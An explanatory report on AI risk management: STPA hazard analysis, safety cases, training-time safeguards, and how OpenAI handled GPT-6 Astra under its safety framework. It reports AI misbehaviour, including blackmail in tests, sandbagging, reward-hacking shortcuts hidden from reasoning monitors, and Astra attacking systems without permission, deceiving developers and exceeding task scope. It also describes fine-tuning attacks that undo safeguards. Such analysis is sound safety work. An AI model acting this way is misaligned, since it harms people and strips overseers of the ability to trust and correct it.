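The shop's options now depend on decisions its team made before launch. If the engineers kept the old system prompt, they can restore it in minutes. If they overwrote it, they have to reconstruct it from memory or write a third version that nobody has tested. If the log records what each payment covered, staff can find every refunded delivery charge and trace the change to the new prompt. If it records only totals, they can see that spending rose but not why. And if the shop deletes its logs after seven days,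 the records of the fault's first three days are gone. Because logs contain customers' messages and cost money to store, there are good reasons to delete them early, so the team has to estimate how long a fault might plausibly go undetected.

Keeping the old version may not be enough. Klein and colleagues used STPA to work out why a service that was producing errors might not return to an earlier version, and found mostly mundane causes. Two teams might share on-call duty and each expect the other to respond. The person on call might lack permission to order a rollback and not see the error message about it. The rollback might wait in a queue behind ordinary releases. In another scenario, the new version no longer needs a supporting program, so somebody switches that program off, and the old version can no longer start. The shop could have the same problem if its old agent depended on a model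 that the developer had since retired.

A delay before an automated change gives people time to step in only if they know about it, as Google found in 2021. Its engineers describe the case in an article for USENIX, a computing association. A Google program reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that wasn't using its full share. The program received usage figures that were too low for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

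Some options disappear even earlier. Once a model has learned from dangerous material, its developer can't filter that material out of the training data without training again. An early analysis is useful partly because it shows a team which decisions it can safely postpone. The shop can change its $200 limit at any time, but it should decide early whether to log refunds, because it can't log them retroactively.

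*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that staff could also use the diagram from step two in an emergency, to explain quickly to executives or regulators who can stop what. Investigators could use it afterwards, because CAST, a related method for studying accidents, starts from the same kind of model.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Even a long list of safeguards doesn't establish that they are sufficient. In some industries, the people responsible for a system have to argue this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. One small part of the shop's safety case might read:

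- Claim: the agent cannot give away more than $5,000 in a day unless a person raises the limit.
- Argument: the payment system enforces the limit, so the claim holds even if the agent misjudges every complaint.
- Evidence: in 500 tests, engineers made the agent request refunds beyond the limit, and the payment system rejected all of them.
- Assumption: the agent has no other way to give customers money.

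A year later the shop lets the agent send gift vouchers. The test results are still accurate, but the claim is now false because the assumption no longer holds. Writing the assumption down gives whoever adds the vouchers a chance to notice the problem.

A team that has completed an STPA can build the whole safety case from it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* starts with the top claim that the system is safe to use. Claims about each loss, hazard, unsafe command and scenario follow in that order, and the bottom level is the evidence that a safeguard deals with each scenario. When the system changes, the team can trace which claims it has to revisit.

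Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published templates. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, object that these versions use the name but not enough of the method. One template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. Without its argument, the shop's safety case would consist of 500 passed tests and a claim, and a reader couldn't tell whether to expect the same result in a 501st test.

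That fault is fairly easy to fix, but AI safety cases also have a harder problem with timing. Engineers normally begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue, at release, that tests have found no dangerous behavior. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and the absence of crashes during tests is only part of the argument for its safety.

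The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers. Engineers choose every part of an aircraft engine, but many of a model's abilities emerge from training and are discovered only through tests, so a safety case for a model will probably always rely more on tests. Still, developers make earlier choices that affect safety, such as which training data and methods to use, and a safety case could give the reasons for them. Feakins and colleagues rightly argue that AI researchers recommend safety cases because safety cases have worked in other industries, and that this reason loses its force if AI developers leave out the practices that made them work.

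A safety case can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document written to justify a decision the company has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both may be right, since a company under pressure to release a system could easily produce the kind of document Greenblatt worries about.

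### Does hazard analysis prevent incidents?

The best-known result comes from a pilot at Google, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis* cites from a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

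Even if both engineers had worked full-time, the pilot would have taken ten engineer-months, a small effort compared with the consequences of four major incidents. But this judgement is made in hindsight. Once an incident has happened, it is easy to match it to something on a long list of defects, and harder to know whether anyone would have prioritised that defect beforehand. The pilot also had no control group, and two good engineers who spent five months looking for problems by their usual methods would have found something too.

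Google's later reports have similar limits. Its engineers write in the USENIX article that they have found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some weeks of engineering work, but they don't estimate how many of those scenarios would have led to an outage. The road-closure analysis took a recorded 26 hours of engineering time. Klein and colleagues write that discovering the flaw later would have taken months, but this is an estimate for an incident that never happened.

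Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They helped develop the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of citing the individual comparisons. The claim may well be true for software, where the older methods' focus on broken parts is a handicap, but a record with no exceptions is still slightly suspicious.

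Trials on AI systems are few and small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and found causes of harm that weren't spelled out in the sketch, such as managers delaying a shutdown to finish urgent research. But the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so reviewing it again with any method would probably have added something.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a more demanding test from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. One team used the security version of STPA to plan the defence of a surveillance system run by AI. A second team then devised 21 attacks on the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attacks, and 10 of the 21 would have succeeded at least partly.

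A team that followed STPA carefully still missed about half of the attacks its opponents devised, which is a reason to be wary of the word "complete". The exercise provides little evidence about whether STPA is better than the alternatives, because no team planned a defence without it. The attackers also used a modified form of STPA, so both teams may have overlooked some of the same attacks. The exercise took place on paper, so the researchers had to judge which attacks would work.

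### How often developers do it

According to the position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), practitioners who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards and rarely adopt STPA or comparable methods. The paper attributes this to the labor involved and the need for experienced safety engineers. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA, the US aviation authority, sponsored a project in which experts from several aviation bodies and NASA applied STPA to real systems.

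Google supports STPA but has had trouble getting its engineers to use it. A three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of the engineers who registered came. Holthaus reports that those who attended enjoyed it, but most didn't then try STPA on their own systems. Google has since moved to short recorded lessons, with templates that engineers fill in for their own systems as they go.

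A small analysis need not take long. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), three people met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total, to analyse a programme that selects training materials about generative AI. The programme is much simpler than an AI agent, and they called their results accurate but not exhaustive.

Language models might reduce the labor of hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposes that they draft parts of the analysis while people check the critical steps. STPA suits this approach because it breaks the work into small, well-defined questions. However, a model may produce a long, plausible list that nobody reads closely. STPA already produces long lists because it considers the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who knows the system has to decide which scenarios matter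 most.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis* recommends a pilot for companies that use no structured method. One or two people would analyse a single danger, compare their findings with those of the company's current methods, and record the hours they spent. This would be better evidence than a judgement in hindsight, especially if the pilot team and the people using the current methods worked without seeing each other's lists of findings. The company could then keep both lists and check them against incidents over the next few years.

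### What remains unsettled

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. It sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: questions on which scientists don't yet agree, conflicts between AI developers' practice and established risk management, and cases where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. It adds that an area with few listed problems may simply be too poorly understood for anyone to describe its problems.

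Each kind of problem needs a different remedy. The rare use of hazard analysis looks mostly like a failure to apply existing knowledge, which money, training or regulation could change. The dispute over safety cases is between two traditions, and the two groups could settle much of it by working together. But however good their practice, developers will still not know how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. For dangers that are unpredictable in this way, they have mostly turned to capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once tests detect certain abilities.

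Risk management normally begins with a statement of what the system is for and where people will use it. The shop can write this in one sentence, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside the agent can't, because the same model also writes software, answers medical questions and does things the developer hasn't thought of. The developer can analyse its own controls, such as who may withdraw the model and what they would need to know first. The shop has to analyse the refunds, and to do that properly it needs the developer to tell it about changes to the model.

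## Do safeguards built in during training work better than those added later?

The developer of the model inside the shop's agent also makes early choices, mostly about training. Researchers can study these choices more rigorously than they can study hazard analysis. They can train versions of a model that differ in only one choice, attack each the same way and compare the results, so they don't have to judge in hindsight which incidents a safeguard would have prevented.

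A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. Post-training is mostly fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, customers fine-tune them for their own work, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it for any purpose.

Safeguards added in post-training tend to be shallow. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve gas still contains whatever it learned about nerve gas in pre-training, and more fine-tuning can bring the answers back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. (*Deployment Corrections* is by a different O'Brien.) The researchers tried leaving the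 dangerous material out of pre-training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering means searching the training data for documents on a dangerous topic and removing them before training starts. With hundreds of millions of documents, the search has to use little computing per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, a program first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed this check, which left only the rest for a small classifier to examine. Anthropic's cascade saves computing in the same way. The whole process in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

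The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they used a strong filter, which removed every document that the word search had flagged, over 8% of the total, without using the classifier. For a third, they used a weaker filter, which applied the classifier in the last stage of pre-training so that more harmless biology stayed in.

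For comparison, they added a safeguard to the unfiltered model after training. They used circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise.

To measure dangerous knowledge without handling real weapons information, the researchers used a published multiple-choice test on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

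Before anyone tampered with the models, the early and late safeguards worked about equally well. Filtering brought scores down to chance on the version with separate answers, while circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice. Both had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added in post-training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard added in post-training.

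O'Brien, Casper and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, while the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or nearly 2,900 chip-hours. An attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage many thousands. They think finding good text to train on would be harder, since the biology test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might well stop an amateur, but it is small for a government.

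### When the knowledge comes back

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. The researchers used Claude to draft 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself.

Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the model's use of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted the range of attacks best. But when attackers fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including the combinations.

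How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what a person could do alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model the right paper could also read the paper. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a capable agent that can find forty papers, notice which of them conflict and turn the rest into a plan. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure that ability.

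For hosted models, the same weakness could be useful, because a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let only trusted users' requests reach it. A vaccine researcher, for example, would get full answers that the model couldn't give to an unknown user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method, studied by Anthropic, that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model that the developer can switch on or off. In both designs, a decision made before training gives staff a control they can use while the system runs.

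The researchers also had Claude write false versions of the biology documents and mixed these into the last stage of pre-training, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This didn't help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Knowledge and behavior

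Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but much less well for preventing harmful behavior. Other researchers had earlier removed toxic and generally harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than models trained on everything. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest an explanation. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of harmful requests to recognize and refuse them.

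Filtering out some kinds of knowledge can cause a similar problem. The clinic's assistant can't warn a doctor about a poisonous dose unless it has learned which doses are poisonous. A developer that filtered out everything a poisoner might want would probably make the assistant more dangerous to patients.

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence for filtering training data, but not quite for acting early in general. Filtering and circuit breaking differ in technique as well as timing, and nobody can filter a model's training data after training. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to apply the same technique at different points.

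### Changing only the starting time

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They used three kinds of safety material. They had a language model rewrite some harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into short conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted tags into harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when a passage was turning dangerous.

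They introduced this material to one model at the start of training, to another after 20% of training, and to a third after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

| Safety material begins | Average score on seven ability tests | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
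| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Starting early did not reduce the models' ability. If anything it helped, which Sam and colleagues attribute to the quality of the rewritten text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at the outset also accepted slightly more harmless requests than those that started late.

The results for safety were less clear-cut. With ordinary text generation, the models that had started after 20% or 60% of training complied with the fewest harmful requests, both immediately after pre-training and after the researchers had trained them to follow instructions. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pre-training, which fits the idea that a model can be shielded too much from unsafe text. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can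 weaken a model's refusals, the one that had started after 20% held up best.

Starting at the outset was usually best with a more careful way of generating text, called SafeBeam. It develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to a harmful tag. This depends on the model having learned the tags well, so more practice would plausibly help. But against an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that break a model's refusals, SafeBeam worked much better with the models that had started at 20% or 60%.

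It is hard to draw a simple rule for developers from these results. A model that starts on safety material at the outset also trains on more of it, because it sees the material over all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for a model that starts after 60% of training. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount alone can't explain their results, because more material didn't consistently make a model safer. But there could still be a best amount somewhere in the middle, with timing hardly mattering. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount at different times.

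They also seem to have pre-trained only one model per setting and measured variation by generating answers repeatedly. Models trained the same way can differ by chance, so some of the differences might disappear if someone repeated the whole experiment.

The earlier the safety material began in training, the more easily a linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations, especially when the material included tags. Anthropic's classifiers use a similar kind of probe. Introducing safety material early might therefore improve the accuracy of monitoring that takes little compute after release, though nobody seems to have tested this on a model in public use.

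### Better training after pre-training

Late training can also improve a model's behavior a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes did appalling things in fictional tests. In one test, an agent learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, and the agent may resort to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

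They mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. In an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model apparently relied on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the tests. The researchers generated thousands of such dilemmas and trained the model on the answers in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

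| Additional training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior helped only a little until the examples included the reasons for it. A more surprising result came from conversations in which a person asks the assistant for advice about, say, a copyright dispute, and the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on these worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. Before this training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that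 step, the misbehavior rate was much higher, at 19%.

Training on the similar dilemmas had a further drawback. It lowered the scores on those tests but did not improve results on a broader automated audit, whereas the advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike the training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that trains a model on dilemmas similar to its own tests makes those tests less useful for detecting misbehaviour, and may not realise it.

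In other experiments, the researchers added training between pre-training and chat training. They used documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, few of which involved blackmail. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, and the models improved further during it.

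These large effects came from measures applied after pre-training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's safety team, likewise singles out supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. These findings don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the researchers were trying to prevent different things. Kutasov's team wanted a model to behave well when nobody was interfering with its weights. They didn't set out to learn whether an attacker could fine-tune the good behavior away, which matters much less for a hosted model. The main results also cover only behavior, so they don't show whether the training makes the model less capable.

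Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, with less supporting detail than the experiments.

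Still, it deserves some weight. Kutasov and colleagues mostly studied models from 2025 and measured a limited set of situations, as they acknowledge. Lindsey was writing seven months later, after Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are consistent if good training generalizes further than bad training, but not far enough to cover what newer agents do.

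### A penalty that taught silence

Some training makes a fault harder to see. Google came across an example by accident, in a training run where a penalty for reward hacking applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this example as a reason why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

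Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have mistakenly concluded that the penalty was working.

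Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the beginning, the model would have left 11 unmentioned. By the end there would be 126, with 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. A perfect monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught 89% of them at first, but only 64% later.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the change was in the direction researchers had feared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective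 than watching only its actions and outputs. They warned that training against such a monitor could teach a model to hide its intentions.

So an early safeguard can weaken a later one. A developer might add the penalty with good intentions, see cleaner reasoning, and release a model whose misconduct is harder for monitors to detect. The safest course is probably to leave the reasoning alone during training and keep it for monitoring. Even then, the reasoning may become a less complete record, as it has with GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations.

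### What to do early, and what nobody has tested at scale

On present evidence, the best time to add a safeguard depends on what it is meant to prevent. A developer that wants a model to lack some dangerous knowledge should filter the training data before pre-training, especially if it plans to publish the weights. The developer can't postpone this decision, and fine-tuning is a poor substitute. Good behavior seems to benefit from training at several stages, and there is less reason to insist on the earliest stage.

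Later training is also easier to revise. Kutasov's team could try many versions of their data because fine-tuning is quick, whereas correcting a mistake in a filter means repeating pre-training. If the filter removed too little, the developer of a hosted model can still use classifiers around the finished model.

These results might not hold for the largest models. The two controlled studies of pre-training used models with 1.7 and 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The smaller models got fewer than 8% of school mathematics problems right. The larger ones had no training as chatbots or agents, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much more capable model might work out the missing biology from the ordinary science that a filter leaves in. It might also need less text to relearn the subject, which would make tampering easier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues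 call for studies of how the effect changes with model size.

Several leading developers say they filter their pre-training data. According to the same researchers, as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter had worked. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

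A direct test would be expensive. Even if the four models that Sam and colleagues compared had shared the parts of training they had in common, the experiment would have taken 3.2 times the computing of a single run. No developer is likely to spend that on its largest model just to settle a question about timing. A developer could instead run the experiment on a series of smaller models, with the same amount of safety material in each, and see whether the best starting time shifts with model size. It would also need to try to undo the training afterwards and check whether the models still wrote openly about their shortcuts.

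## Do safety commitments made in advance hold when they are tested?

Developers often find out what a large model can do only after training it, so they can't choose every safeguard beforehand. But they can decide in advance how they will respond to what they find. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which abilities would worry it, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. Most such efforts remain voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, although some laws now require them. The company that made the promise usually also runs the tests and decides whether a model passes.

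### The four parts of a framework

A safety framework needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a list of required safeguards, and a rule for pausing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

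In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the defenders don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal.

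OpenAI first runs automated tests. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then examine the model more closely. The company tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. It still treats the result as a minimum for the model's abilities, since someone may later get the model to do more.

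A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do severe damage from inside OpenAI. The company must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

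Each part can fail. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear to be below a threshold it has passed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when its testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Under the framework, staff should either overcome sandbagging or assume the highest ability the model might plausibly have. This is sensible, but staff can do it only if they suspect sandbagging.

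The standard for safeguards is vague too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general directions for preventing misuse but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### Three companies' rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had the four parts. Anthropic has since changed its rule for pausing.

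| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 and the February 2026 revision | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Levels for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Version 2.2 also covered cyber operations. | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
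| Tests | Automated tests, then closer study by experts where needed | Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability, including trials of how much it helps novices | Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability, with a stated timing |
| Safeguards | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A required standard of security and protection against misuse for each threshold | Security for the weights and protection against misuse |
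| Pausing | No release at High without adequate safeguards. No further development at Critical until standards exist. | Version 2.2 had conditions for halting release and development. The revision withdrew a commitment to pause training. | Conditions for halting release and development |

Companies can set different rules under similar headings. On biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the help would add expected harm on a severe scale, so its staff must estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do. This test is closer to what people care about, but it leaves more room for an optimistic guess.

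Nine of the twelve companies had written conditions for halting a release, and eight had written conditions for halting development. These commitments are tested only when a model reaches a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had such a model in August 2026. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and the company was already tightening its security. Astra had no part in the break-in.

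| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | No halt, unless a model had reached Critical |
| August 7 | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical |
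| August 18 | Was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many smaller jobs | The same |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | The same, or a halt until standards exist if Astra counted as Critical |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both in development and on release |
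| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days | The same |

OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its August 7 conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It didn't wait for proof that Astra was Critical. Several developers had taken the same approach in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that they released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

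The evidence OpenAI published on September 1 was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two zero-days that it had not been asked to find. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser, which only had to open a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

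The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the systems named in this evidence are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued for months about what "many" means, but it applied the stricter label despite the delay and expense.

### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The framework's wording is "halt further development", but OpenAI stopped only some of it. Astra work that met the new controls continued, as did smaller training runs.

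OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. Until September 1 it had said only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt, for a model that may be approaching that level. Any halt would also last only until the company had specified suitable standards, and OpenAI began to introduce stricter ones on August 7.

This reading makes the rule rather weak, because a company could reach the threshold, write down some standards the same day, and have no obligation to stop. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on August 18 it still described that update as something it would do. So the company was working out the rules for a Critical model when it already had one, which planning early should prevent.

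The framework also may not have caused every pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in. But OpenAI said in its September account that the two-week pause came after that incident and served to harden its training systems. The threshold explains the August 7 restrictions much better, since OpenAI announced them within a day of its finding and cited the framework as the reason.

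OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also stopped staff from using new Astra models as coding agents until the models had passed alignment tests, and then gave only a few people access at first.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first raising the alarm, so the safeguards had to improve quickly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers around the model provide further protection.

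OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without permission. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute published much less favorable results (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In the institute's simulations, Astra attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers, posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behavior concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it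 attacked some targets it had described as real.

The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results can be right. OpenAI built its test around an incident it had just spent weeks studying. Astra may have become better behaved in situations like that one and not in others, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas that resembled Anthropic's own tests. A company can follow every step of a safety framework and still wrongly conclude from such tests that its safeguards are sufficient.

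### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

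According to Jackson, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and it more often went beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also reported that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if it honestly reports what it did.

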